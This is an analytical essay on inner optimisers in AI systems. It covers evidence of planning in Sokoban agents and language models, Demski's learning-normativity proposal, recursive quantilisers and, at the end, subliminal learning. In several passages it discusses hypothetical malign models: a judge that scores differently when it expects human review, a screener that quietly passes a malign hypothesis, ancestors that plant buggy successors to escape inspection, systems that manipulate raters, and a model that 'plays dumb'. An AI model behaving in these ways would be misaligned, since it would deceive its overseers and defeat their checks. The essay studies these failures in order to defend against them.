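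In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning) and to write a context that the word or idea fits (backward planning). The second requirement excludes a model that only predicts what comes later. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens but doesn't need to plan them.

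Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and it had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Switching off such features made it worse at these cases. Where a model had answered wrongly, multiplying the features by five made the right answer much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The features worked partly through other features that promote "a" or "an", so the effect was not just a direct association between two words.

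Hanna and Ameisen then gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The models generally showed little sign of a plan when they started the second line. Near the end of that line, they retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line and used it to choose a word. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

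To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written for the new rhyme. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed each line. It found a suitable word about equally often for both, so the earlier words of the new line had apparently not helped prepare for the rhyme. In a few cases, the 14-billion-parameter model did seem to plan a short phrase, with a feature for "night" becoming active before it wrote "in the night".

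Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break in all three families, more reliably in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity, only Gemma-3-27B's rhyme changed substantially. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) account for about 90 per cent of the transfer. In all the other models, the rhyme still depended on the rhyming word in the first line.

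*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. The paper counts a representation as forward planning if it encodes properties of a later word, such as its rhyme family. But a model could encode the sound "-ayed" because it has just read "stayed", without having chosen "laid" for the next line. Ma and Rui's result suggests that this happens often. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word well in advance is better for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B than for open models in general.

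### Learning inside a prompt

An optimiser could also operate below the level of the weights, when a model learns from examples in its prompt. According to Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers learn this way by fitting a linear rule to the examples, which would make the transformers inner optimisers of the regression error.

The idea is easiest to see in linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier text. Each example provides a key k and a value v, and the layer adds their product to a running memory M:

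M(new) = M(old) + v kᵀ

Behrouz and colleagues show that this is one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the inner objective −⟨Mk, v⟩. That objective is low when the memory's response to k points in the same direction as v.

The same sum can also fit a rule. Suppose a prompt shows that 1 goes to 2 and that 2 goes to 4. If M starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the total squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives:

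M = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

For an input of 3, the layer now returns 6. It has learned to double numbers without any change to its weights. A linear attention layer does the same calculation if it scales its sum by 0.2.

This equation alone doesn't show that a model has learned to optimise. A linear attention layer updates its memory this way even before training, because the update is part of its design. Training determines which keys and values go in. If the update alone made something an inner optimiser, every such layer would be one, and an inspector who found it would learn nothing about what the model had learned. This exact equation also doesn't apply to standard transformers, which use a more complicated form of attention.

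Experiments on trained transformers are more informative. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* pointed out that averaging the nearest examples could not explain the performance of the transformers that matched a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Those transformers also coped fairly well with unfamiliar kinds of input. In a 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, a probe could partly read the coefficients of a linear rule from a transformer's activity, and seemed to do better in later layers. This would be expected if the network refined its estimate step by step, but the commenter reported no test in which changing that estimate changed the answer.

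Such results are also hard to apply to ordinary language models. The transformers that matched the small network had been trained specifically to learn from a few examples, so a general learning procedure was a direct way to reduce their error. A model trained on ordinary text may instead use the examples in a prompt mainly to recognise a task it already knows. Both kinds of model would improve with more examples, but only the first would need to fit a new rule. Behrouz and colleagues' 2025 derivation doesn't settle whether a language model fits a new rule or recognises a known task, because it rewrites a layer's equations and doesn't measure what the layer learned in training.

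Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) object instead that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. The procedure adjusts an estimate and does not plan how to affect anything outside the prompt, so it is a poor model of the dangerous case even if it counts as optimisation.

### Does gradient descent favour search?

Gradient descent lowers the error on the training data and doesn't favour search for its own sake. NicholasKees and janus give one reason to expect search anyway, which is that it can store a complicated policy compactly. For example, a short program that looks ahead can replace a thick book of chess openings. But search takes more computation each time the network runs than looking up a stored answer does.

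Search requires an especially large number of parameters in a transformer, which needs a separate copy of every step that the search repeats. One commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* thought this might be manageable, since networks can pack many functions into the same parameters, and a general search would be useful for many tasks.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their error. Ordinary training on text also reduces the pressure to plan, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as input for the next prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier outputs, and Hanna and Ameisen expect this to create more pressure to plan.

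The Sokoban agent fits this account well. It learned by reinforcement learning in a game where mistakes can be permanent, and it reuses the same weights three times per move. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts messy heuristics instead of clean search, but says its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence of this kind. Reusing weights may not be essential, since both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 Sokoban study report signs of causally effective plans in a ResNet, which passes its input through a stack of layers without looping back. So the argument is a reason to expect less search in some networks and under some kinds of training, but it can't rule out search in general.

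### Do the signatures carry over?

These cases differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to build a detector:

| Case | Where the options are | How the network evaluates them | Can researchers find the objective separately from the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | In channels with one number per square, where several routes can be active together | Blocked routes weaken, and the strongest remaining route suppresses the others | Partly, since separate channels mark the targets, but the preference for short routes is built into how routes grow |
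| Rhyming in language models | In features for a sound or a particular word | Nobody has shown a comparison between candidate words | The required sound is readable, and changing it can change the rhyme |
| Fitting a rule inside a prompt | In one current estimate, which changes as the model reads | By how well it agrees with the examples | In linear attention, the objective is implicit in the update rule |

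Researchers can see options competing in Sokoban but can't point to a complete objective. In rhyming, the rhyming sound is something like an objective, and it comes closest to the target that NicholasKees and janus expect a general search to take as an input. But researchers haven't seen options compete there, and looking up a rhyme is much narrower than general search.

Signatures found in one network also appear in very similar networks. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) trained four more DRC agents from different random starting points and found the same kinds of route channels, extension weights and competition between routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man.

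The results are less encouraging across different language models. In Gemma-3-27B, activity at the line break controls the rhyme. Probes find the same activity in all three model families, but changing it has almost no effect in any other model that Ma and Rui tested. An inspector who had studied only Gemma-3-27B and then probed the others would wrongly conclude that this activity controls the rhyme in them too. Even within one model, Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing a couplet. They saw a recurring pattern, in which features for a planned word activate other features that prepare for it, but no single planning circuit.

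None of these studies tested whether a signature transfers between levels of learning, for example from a model to the system that trained it. Route channels depend on Sokoban's grid, so there is no obvious place to look for them in the company's judge-trainer. Competition between options is more general and might appear in both, but harmless planners would have it too.

None of the studies showed that an inner searcher was malign. The Sokoban agent comes closest to having a wrong objective. It chooses the route that connects first, which in ordinary levels is usually the shortest, but when researchers edited its internal state, it chose the first to connect even though a shorter one existed. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign, since the worst result is a longer walk. Hanna and Ameisen considered what their results meant for scheming, and found little complex planning in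 Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Planning increased with size in these models, so the finding offers little reassurance about much larger ones.

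## The proposal to share knowledge of malign optimisers across levels

Even one small Sokoban agent was too complicated for Taufeeque and colleagues to interpret completely. Nobody could examine every hypothesis a learner considers in such detail, let alone do it at several levels of learning. Demski proposes that people judge some of the hypotheses and that the learning system works out from their judgements what makes a hypothesis malign. His claim that malign optimisers look the same at each level is one part of the argument for this. He develops the argument over three essays, *Learning Normativity*, *Recursive Quantilizers II* and *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), and it can be put in six steps:

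1. At no level can people write down a measure of error, or give feedback, that is right in every case. A system therefore has to be able to learn at every level.
2. Some faults do not show in outputs, so people need to judge hypotheses as well.
3. People cannot inspect every hypothesis, so the system has to generalise from the ones they do judge.
4. A separate model could learn to judge hypotheses, but it might itself be malign.
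5. Feedback therefore has to reach every part of the system that adapts, including the part that applies feedback.
6. People cannot give enough feedback at every level, so what the system learns at one level has to help at the others.

### Feedback that may be wrong

The company's judge learns from human ratings, and some of those ratings are wrong. If the system treats every rating as certain, it can never recover from a mistake. *Learning Normativity* considers a partial remedy called *virtual evidence*, in which the person giving feedback says how strongly it should count and the system weighs it against its other evidence. Suppose the system gives odds of 4 to 1 that a medical answer is right, and a doctor marks it wrong with a strength of 9 to 1. The odds become 4 to 9, so the probability falls from 80 per cent to about 31. If another doctor then marks the answer right with the same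 strength, the probability returns to 80 per cent.

Virtual evidence helps with feedback that may be false, but not with feedback that means something other than it seems to. Demski points out that people who call something "weird" often mean it is unusual but sometimes mean it is bad. People who say they don't understand something often mean they don't endorse it. Labels for malign hypotheses could have the same problem. If engineers labelled some judges "bad" only because they found them hard to follow, a system that took the label literally would learn to distrust complicated judges and might keep trusting simple malign ones.

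The system could learn what people mean by their feedback, but only from more feedback, which people could also get wrong. Each attempt to correct one level adds another above it. People can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, and *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that uncertainty at the higher levels makes learning at the lower ones almost impossible. For example, if the judge-trainer has no information about whether high ratings go to accurate answers or flattering ones, collecting more ratings will not produce a judge that scores accurate answers above flattering ones.

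Rating a system's outputs cannot rule out manipulation, for the same reason that it cannot stop the system from treating its reward button as what matters. A system might adopt the hypothesis that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, even if it got that feedback by manipulating them. This hypothesis predicts the ratings correctly, so ratings cannot rule it out, but a person who could see the hypothesis could reject it.

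### Why deleting a hypothesis is not enough

A Bayesian learner can remove a hypothesis after such a rejection, but it does not lower the weights of similar hypotheses. Suppose programs a1 and a2 have weights of 0.30 and 0.20 and share a prefix, while b1 has a weight of 0.50 and a different prefix. If an inspector finds that a1 is malign and deletes it, the learner divides the remaining weights by 0.70, which raises a2 from 0.20 to 0.286.

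The learner needs some way to represent why the inspector deleted a1. A simple way is to assume that each branch (a group of programs with the same prefix) is either good or bad. A branch is bad with probability 0.2. A program is malign with probability 0.9 if its branch is bad and 0.05 if its branch is good. Before any inspection, each program therefore has a 22 per cent chance of being malign.

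Finding that a1 is malign now says something about its branch:

P(branch a is bad | a1 is malign) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

The chance that a2 is malign rises to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 75 per cent, while the chance for b1 stays at 22 per cent. If the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program is benign, and then rescales, a2 falls to about 0.12:

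| Program | Weight at the start | After deleting a1 | After finding a1 malign, with a judgement of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.12 |
| b1 | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.88 |

If the inspector had instead found that a1 was benign, the chance that a2 was malign would have fallen from 22 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The example assumes that if one program is malign, others with the same prefix are likely to be malign too, which may not be true. In the programming language that Xu imagines, nearly every complicated program begins with the command that runs Python. One malign program in that branch would make the system suspicious of almost every useful program. The system therefore has to learn which similarities matter. Demski calls also making the learner suspicious of similar-looking programs in other branches a "stretch goal".

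*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes the underlying problem as a gap in learning theory. Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its total error in predicting observations, but no such limit on its errors in judging hypotheses. If people label a thousand programs as malign or benign, nothing limits how many mistakes the learner will make about the next thousand. Demski wants a theory that provides such limits, whether or not it is Bayesian.

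### A separate model to judge hypotheses

The obvious way to get the numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.05 is to train a second model, a *screener*, on people's labels to predict which hypotheses are malign. Demski rejects this because people could not give process-level feedback on the screener. Without some reason to think otherwise, he expects hypotheses about how to screen to be "just as often malign" as the hypotheses they screen.

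A malign screener could be very hard to notice. It might apply the same rule as an honest one, except that it always passes a2. After the inspector's finding about a1, the weight of a2 would rise to 0.34, higher than after a simple deletion. Both screeners fit every label people have given, and will keep doing so until someone labels a2.

"Just as often" is only a default assumption. A screener has a narrower task than an answerer, so the company might be able to use a smaller model that is easier to inspect. But a screener that recognises sophisticated malign optimisers has to represent how they work, which is most of what a malign screener would need. The worry about benign hypotheses that already contain a planner therefore applies here too.

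If a second screener checks the first, something must check the second, and so on. Demski wants to avoid this regress with *whole-process feedback*, which reaches every adaptive part of the system, including the part that applies feedback. In the company's case, an engineer could object to how the answerer chose an answer, how the judge scored it, how the judge-trainer produced the judge, or how the system responded to the engineer's previous objection.

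In the discussion of *Learning Normativity*, one commenter suggested a more practical version, in which a person oversees a model with help from an earlier version of it. The model learns from the person's verdicts and by imitating how the person reaches them. Demski thought this could do a version of what he wanted, but he was looking for a theory of how such feedback generalises.

Another commenter, responding to *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, questioned whether real minds have levels, arguing that people's thoughts about things and their thoughts about those thoughts are mixed together and take the same form. Demski agreed that a system need not sort its thoughts into levels. He only wants it to accept feedback of every kind, including feedback on how to learn a value function. He sees whole-process feedback as an argument against dividing a system into levels.

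If the commenter is right about future AI systems, sharing knowledge between levels might take little special effort, because the same machinery would handle thoughts of every kind. But the company would find it harder to use what it knows about the levels, since it could no longer identify one component as the judge and another as the judge-trainer.

### Hypotheses that judge themselves

If there is no separate screener, the hypotheses have to evaluate one another and themselves. One commenter thought a few people could probably work out how to do this in a few years of part-time work. The system might keep a log of its thoughts, and a component might read the log and modify the system, occasionally including the component itself. The commenter mainly worried that this might take too much computation, or that the system might accidentally remove its own ability to improve further.

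Demski agreed that this might not take many years, but described a difficulty in principle. Each hypothesis would include claims about the world and about which hypotheses deserve trust, so the system's trust in a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusts that hypothesis. In the simplest case, a benign hypothesis and a malign one each endorse only themselves. If the system bases its trust on endorsements, weighted by its existing trust in the hypotheses that give them, any division of trust between the two is stable, so the starting weights decide the outcome.

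Demski also suspected that such a system would have to violate Bayes' law. Suppose hypotheses A and B give the same probability to an observation. Under Bayes' law, the observation can't change the ratio of their weights. But if B was trusted partly because of a third hypothesis, C, and the observation discredits C, B should lose some trust relative to A. The example with branches avoids this problem because its probabilities are fixed from outside, but the problem appears once the hypotheses supply those probabilities.

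Jérémy's June 2021 review of *Learning Normativity*, written with the approval of Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, raises a similar objection. A level that accepts feedback about itself stops the regress, but the result depends heavily on the prior it starts with, and different self-examining systems may reach different conclusions. Jérémy also asks who would give feedback on how the system applies a shared rule such as Occam's razor. The same question applies to a shared description of malign optimisers. If the company's engineers can correct the description but not how the system applies it, they have only moved the screener.

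Demski acknowledges in *Learning Normativity* that the system must start in a benign state, because a malign one could reinterpret people's feedback to suit itself. He hopes that if the system starts out well enough, it will improve its own judgement from there. But the company would need a way to know that its starting system was benign, which is close to the problem it wanted the system to help with. The proposal is therefore better suited to extending a small amount of trustworthy judgement than to creating it.

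### How a lesson could pass between levels

Shah asked Demski how feedback at one level would affect the others. Demski replied, in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, that his design uses a single system to answer questions at every level. The system must have a compact description, so it can't store separate knowledge for each level and has to reuse what it knows. In a neural network, for example, the same internal units would serve several levels, so a correction at one level would change those units and affect judgements at the others.

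Feedback can also pass upwards because a verdict is an example of judging. When an engineer rejects a judge for rewarding flattery, the system learns something about that judge and gets an example of how to assess judges, which the judge-trainer has to learn. The system can also infer that a good way of producing judge-trainers would favour ones that agree with the engineer.

A compact description encourages sharing, but doesn't ensure that the system shares the right lesson. The system might conclude from the engineer's verdict that polite language is bad, and apply this mistake at every level. The pressure to share is also much weaker in the company's actual arrangement, where the answerer, judge and judge-trainer are separate and may have little in common internally.

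The lesson would also have to carry over from simple cases to difficult ones. *Learning Normativity* predicts that, without powerful tools for understanding models, people will be able to label only very simple examples, and the system will have to generalise from these to hypotheses that nobody can understand. An engineer might label toy answerers with obvious faults and hope that the system will then recognise a sophisticated malign judge-trainer, which is both a harder case and at a different level. Sharing between levels could work among toy models without helping with the difficult cases.

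### Three meanings of "the same at each level"

Demski's claim that information about malign optimisers is the same at each level can mean at least three things:

| Reading | What would be the same | How an inspector could use it |
|---|---|---|
| One definition | What the word "malign" means | To decide which models to call malign, once their effects are known |
| Same evidence | The signs that a model is malign | To know what to look for at a new level |
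| Same detector | A trained detector's ability to tell malign models from benign ones | To screen models at a new level with few new labels, or none |

The company can easily apply one definition to answerers, judges and judge-trainers. Each is malign if relying on its output would be catastrophic. But a shared definition doesn't help anyone recognise the next case. The word "poisonous" means the same for mushrooms and for fish, but learning to recognise poisonous mushrooms doesn't help a person tell which fish are safe to eat.

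It is less clear that the same evidence indicates malignity at every level. Suppose 5 per cent of answerers are malign, and an engineer checks whether an answerer has a detailed internal picture of what graders approve of. If 80 per cent of malign answerers have one but only 10 per cent of benign ones do, an answerer with such a picture has about a 30 per cent chance of being malign. But a judge's task is to predict human ratings, so practically every judge will have such a picture, whether malign or benign. If 5 per cent of judges are malign, a judge with the picture still has about a 5 per cent chance of being malign.

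Other signs might transfer better. For example, a model might change its behaviour depending on whether it predicts that anyone will check its output. A malign answerer might answer differently when a question looked like a test. A malign judge might give different scores when it predicted that a human panel would review them, and a malign judge-trainer might produce worse judges when it predicted no later human verdicts. Few benign models would have a good reason to do this at any level. The engineer would still have to find the relevant computation in each model, and it might take a different form each time.

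A shared detector would be the most useful but also the hardest to achieve. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from the answerer's internal activity may have nothing to read in the judge-trainer if the judge-trainer is a procedure rather than a network. If the company built all three learners from copies of the same language model, the probe would at least run on each of them, but the company would have to measure whether it was still accurate. In Demski's design, people judge the same kind of object at every level, so a shared detector is easier to imagine there than in the company's system.

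We can put a number on how much sharing would help. Suppose an engineer finds some suspicious pattern in a judge, and a1 had the same pattern. Let s be the probability that a pattern that is bad in answerers is bad in judges too, and one that is good in answerers is good in judges. Otherwise the finding about a1 tells us nothing about the judge. With the same probabilities as before, the chance that the judge is malign is:

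| s | Chance that the judge is malign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 75% |

Taken literally, Demski's claim implies that s is 1. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* says more cautiously that patterns people want to avoid at one level will "very often" be ones they want to avoid at all levels.

Besides a shared definition, the proposal needs a shared detector, or at least a learned judgement that stays useful at a new level. Shared evidence would help human inspectors, but Demski wants the system to cover levels that people may never inspect, so the system itself has to recognise malign hypotheses there. If the company can label some judges, even a moderate value of s would reduce the number of labels it needs. But s would need to be close to 1 if the company can't label any judge-trainers, because the system's verdicts on them would then depend entirely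 on transfer.

Sharing a detector across levels also carries a risk, because a malign optimiser that can evade it at one level may be able to evade it at all of them. Separate detectors would need more labels, but they might make different mistakes.

### The exchange between Shah and Demski

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reviewed the proposal for his Alignment Newsletter and then discussed it with Demski in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*. He doubted that people can give good feedback at high levels. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, because people would have to provide a lot of information at many levels. But he said the system only has to be able to accept feedback at any level, not receive it at every level. It could learn from feedback at some levels to avoid patterns such as manipulating people, and then avoid them at other levels too.

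Shah asked why a system should handle feedback at high levels if nobody ever gave any. He also asked whether Demski would accept a system limited to five levels if it turned out that people could not give feedback above level five.

Demski answered that it would depend on the reason. People might fail at level six because they can't keep so many levels in mind. In that case, he would want the system to reason as if it had received the feedback they would have given with a better memory, as long as they agreed that a better memory would make them better reasoners. The system could also use what people do at one level as evidence about the next. If a panel consistently gives less weight to ratings from tired raters, its members would probably endorse a rule that does so. But people have habits they don't endorse, so the system would have to learn when this inference fails.

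He compared his aim to Bayes' law, which gives a rule for updating on any proposition, although people only need to update on a narrow range of them. He had seen the same kinds of problem come up at several levels, and each time it was tempting to move up another level. A theory that covered every level might solve the general problem instead of moving it to the next level.

Demski then said that process-level feedback usually applies directly to all levels, with no need to generalise from one to another. His strongest statement about malign optimisers was that "anti-daemon ideas would apply at every meta-level." Each level would give heavy weight to checks for inner optimisers when evaluating candidates.

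This is plausible for feedback in the form of a general rule, such as "reject any hypothesis that plans how to get past its checks". The rule isn't specific to any level, so it applies to the judge-trainer as much as to the answerer. But the system still has to recognise when a judge-trainer is planning this, which may take different evidence than it does for an answerer. If the feedback consists of labels on particular answerers, the system also has to work out the rule. So even if an idea applies directly at every level, detection depends on how well the system can generalise.

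#### Could a simpler training method do the same?

Shah also argued that a model's training scheme and the model itself need not interpret feedback in the same way. Researchers often assume *Boltzmann rationality*, the rule that people are more likely to choose actions they value more:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

A higher β means that people choose the best action more reliably. Demski objected that such a rule would eventually give a very capable system badly wrong ideas about what people value, because the system has to treat the most common action as the most valued. If 70 per cent of people gave the same wrong answer to a puzzle, the system would infer that people prefer the wrong answer.

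Shah replied that training a model with a simple, incorrect rule can still give it a much more careful understanding. Developers could use such a rule to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to interpret instructions according to what people probably meant. The model could then apply this understanding at every level without special machinery for levels, much as people use similar heuristics to think about different things.

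Shah's argument is a good reason to doubt that developers need Demski's machinery to get generalisation across levels. It doesn't show that the generalisation will be correct, as Shah acknowledged. He thought the remaining problems were mainly about whether the network had learned the intended concept, which is the inner alignment problem. A model that appears to interpret instructions carefully might be doing so to serve another objective. Demski's proposal is meant to let people give feedback about this, but it too would depend on whether the system had learned the intended concept of malignity.

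#### Early feedback and the order of lessons

Shah raised a dilemma for any system that learns how to interpret feedback. If the order of the feedback matters, a few early mistakes might lock the system into a bad way of interpreting all later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, he did not see how the system could consistently improve its interpretation over time.

Demski's solution was to put all the feedback in one pool and restart training whenever people add to it. Each time, the system starts with a simple, literal interpretation of the whole pool, uses the result to build a better interpretation, and applies that to the whole pool again. New feedback therefore has the same chance to influence the starting point as old feedback, and the final system still uses the most sophisticated interpretation. Demski admitted that restarting training after every correction would be impractical,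 but he wanted to show that the dilemma could be avoided in principle.

Shah still thought that the first few pieces of feedback might lock in a bad interpretation. Demski said this was wrong for a system that restarts. They didn't resolve the disagreement, and Shah suspected that they had different versions of the design in mind. Restarting removes the advantage of early feedback, but it can't help if people make the same mistake throughout the pool, or if the simple initial interpretation is bad enough to produce a malign system on every run.

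#### How much does the method have to handle?

Their deeper disagreement was about how ambitious a method should be. Shah saw no need for one that works at any level of capability. He preferred methods whose failures developers could notice and fix. For example, a classifier could check whether a situation is on an approved list. The system would use the advanced model only in those situations and a safer policy in all others, and the developers could extend the list over time.

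Demski worried that developers might misjudge how capable a system was. He thought GPT-3 was smarter than its outputs suggested, because it could imitate many kinds of people, and that its training led it to "play dumb". Tools adequate for a system somewhat more intelligent than a human may fail if the system is much more intelligent than its developers believed. Shah thought developers might be able to find techniques that would keep working when computing power or data grew by several orders of magnitude.

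Shah's classifier would also need some protection from inner optimisers, the same problem that led Demski to reject a separate, unexamined screener. Shah suggested that the classifier share most of its weights with the model it controls. This would save computation, but a malign objective in the shared weights could then affect both the model and the decision about when to use it. He also proposed testing the classifier and inspecting it with interpretability tools.

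Demski conceded that his approach might need so much competence to get started that developers would already have to know how to align a superhuman system, in which case his approach would be unnecessary. He also thought methods like Shah's might keep successive systems aligned long enough to produce one capable and trustworthy enough to start his process.

### Later work on the proposal

Jérémy's review judged that *Learning Normativity* described a difficult and interesting class of problems but had not argued that solving them was critical for safety, though it acknowledged that Demski had since done so in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. The review noted that a system can learn every level at once only if the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information. If each new level brought more important considerations than the last, the system could never catch up,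 however much the levels shared.

Demski next worked on defining the inner alignment problem formally, in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. People concerned with values have also since taken an interest in his design. A February 2024 essay, *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, looks for ways AI systems could learn to act well even if no fixed set of correct human values exists. It compares Demski's design with Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms's account of how people settle on conventions, and with Richard Pettigrew's method for weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves.

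The essay presents Demski's design as the most promising starting point because the design is meant to improve on its initial values while remaining open to further change. It calls the design "a bit sketchy and abstract", expresses uncertainty about how to put it into code, and announces a small experiment to compare the three approaches. The essay's criteria are good behaviour, openness to new values and ease of implementation. Because these do not include the ability to recognise malign optimisers, its favourable verdict does not support the claim that such optimisers look the same at each level.

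## Recursive quantilisation, a design for learning every level at once

Demski designed two versions of a system that learns at every level. He described the first in *Learning Normativity*, found faults in it, and replaced it with the second in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. Both depend on quantilisation, a cautious way of choosing among options.

### Choosing from the top fraction

A maximiser picks the option with the highest score. If the score leaves out something important, the winning option may sacrifice it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a milder method in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper*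 (2015), which announced the work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

Let c be the probability that a random draw from the trusted distribution is catastrophic. At worst, every catastrophic option ranks in the top fraction, which has a total probability of q. Therefore:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophic and in the top fraction) / q ≤ c/q

If c is 0.00001 and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 0.001. Out of a million equally likely plans, for example, ten would be catastrophic and 10,000 would be in the top 1 per cent. Even if all ten were among those 10,000, a random pick from the 10,000 would have only a one in a thousand chance of being catastrophic. A maximiser would choose a catastrophic plan every time if one of the ten had the highest score.

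This bound holds whatever the scores are. Even if a malign judge put all ten catastrophic plans at the top of the ranking, the risk would still be one in a thousand. That makes quantilisation attractive for a system whose judges may be malign. Taylor also proved a version for costs in general, in which the expected cost of relying on a quantiliser with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times that of relying on the trusted distribution. Quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit costs in this way.

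However, the bound covers only one choice. A system that made a thousand independent choices, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a more basic problem: where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its error rate. Lowering q seems to improve performance but raise the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no special reason to use quantilisation in any new agents it builds. This matters for a design in which quantilisers choose other quantilisers.

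### Bundles that choose bundles

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution, a value of q and a value function to score options. Demski doesn't expect people to specify any of these perfectly, so he wants the system to learn them. But learning requires a search, which can also go wrong if it optimises too hard, so he uses another quantiliser for that search. This quantiliser needs its own distribution, q and value function, and so on without end.

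*Learning Normativity* avoids an infinite number of separate learners by using one kind of object for everything. Demski calls it a "unified type for all arguments", but "bundle" is shorter. A bundle is a program or network that supplies an answer to the user's question, a value function, a trusted distribution over bundles and a value of q. The system uses bundles to choose other bundles:

1. It draws three bundles at random from an initial population.
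2. It takes the value function from one, the trusted distribution from another and q from the last.
3. It ranks the bundles in that trusted distribution by that value function, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.
4. It repeats this process to produce a new population, and then draws from the new population in the same way.
5. It stops when another round would leave the mix of bundles unchanged. The user gets the answer from a bundle drawn at random from this final population.

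Each bundle has three parents, so producing a single bundle after ten rounds takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, starting bundles.

Many populations would remain unchanged by another round, including useless and dangerous ones. The initial population determines which of them the system reaches, so the system learns by changing how much weight it gives to different possible initial populations. It treats each piece of feedback as evidence about bundles, and then favours initial populations that lead to better ones. Feedback at the levels of the company's answerer, judge and judge-trainer would work as follows:

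| Feedback | Bundles that lose weight |
|---|---|
| A doctor marks an answer as wrong | Those that give this answer |
| A panel disagrees with the score of an answer | Those whose value function gives this score |
| Researchers record how people really behave | Those whose trusted distribution fits the records badly |
| A reviewer objects to how the system chose a trusted distribution | Those whose value function favours such distributions in other bundles |
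| An engineer finds suspicious code in a bundle | That bundle, and those that tend to select it |

Every level uses the same bundles, so these corrections carry over from one level to the others. Lowering the weight of whatever tends to select a bad bundle also generalises further than deleting that bundle would.

The method needs a huge amount of computation, because the system has to run the whole process many times to find out where one initial population leads. People also can't judge an initial population by checking its members separately. Demski compares this to tossing a coin twice and asking whether the results differ. They never differ if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but they differ half the time if the coin is fair. Similarly, two initial populations might each lead to a safe result, while a mixture of them leads to a dangerous one.

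### Malign ancestors that disappear

Demski soon found a serious flaw in this design. If most of the bundles in the initial population are malign, they could select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs that serve their ancestors' goals. After a few rounds, the original malign bundles would be gone, and an inspector looking at the final population would find nothing to penalise.

The system would then learn nothing from the inspector's feedback. Suppose the system gives equal weight to a benign initial population and a malign one, and both lead to final populations with no visibly malign bundles. The inspector is certain to find nothing in either case, so the weights stay equal.

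Sharing knowledge between levels doesn't solve this problem, because a good description of malign optimisers is useful only if there is still a malign optimiser to inspect. The buggy successors may not be optimisers at all, so a detector trained on malign optimisers might miss them.

People could inspect the initial population and remove any malign bundles they found. But no earlier bundle selected these bundles, so the system would have no selector to penalise and wouldn't generalise from the removal. Demski considered allowing only initial populations that another round would leave unchanged. A malign bundle in such a population would have to persist, so feedback could reach both it and whatever keeps selecting it. However, he didn't know how to find these populations without running bundles that might be malign.

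### Subliminal learning as an analogy

Demski's argument is theoretical, but experiments on language models give a partial analogy. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same underlying model but never sees the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student what its favourite animal is.

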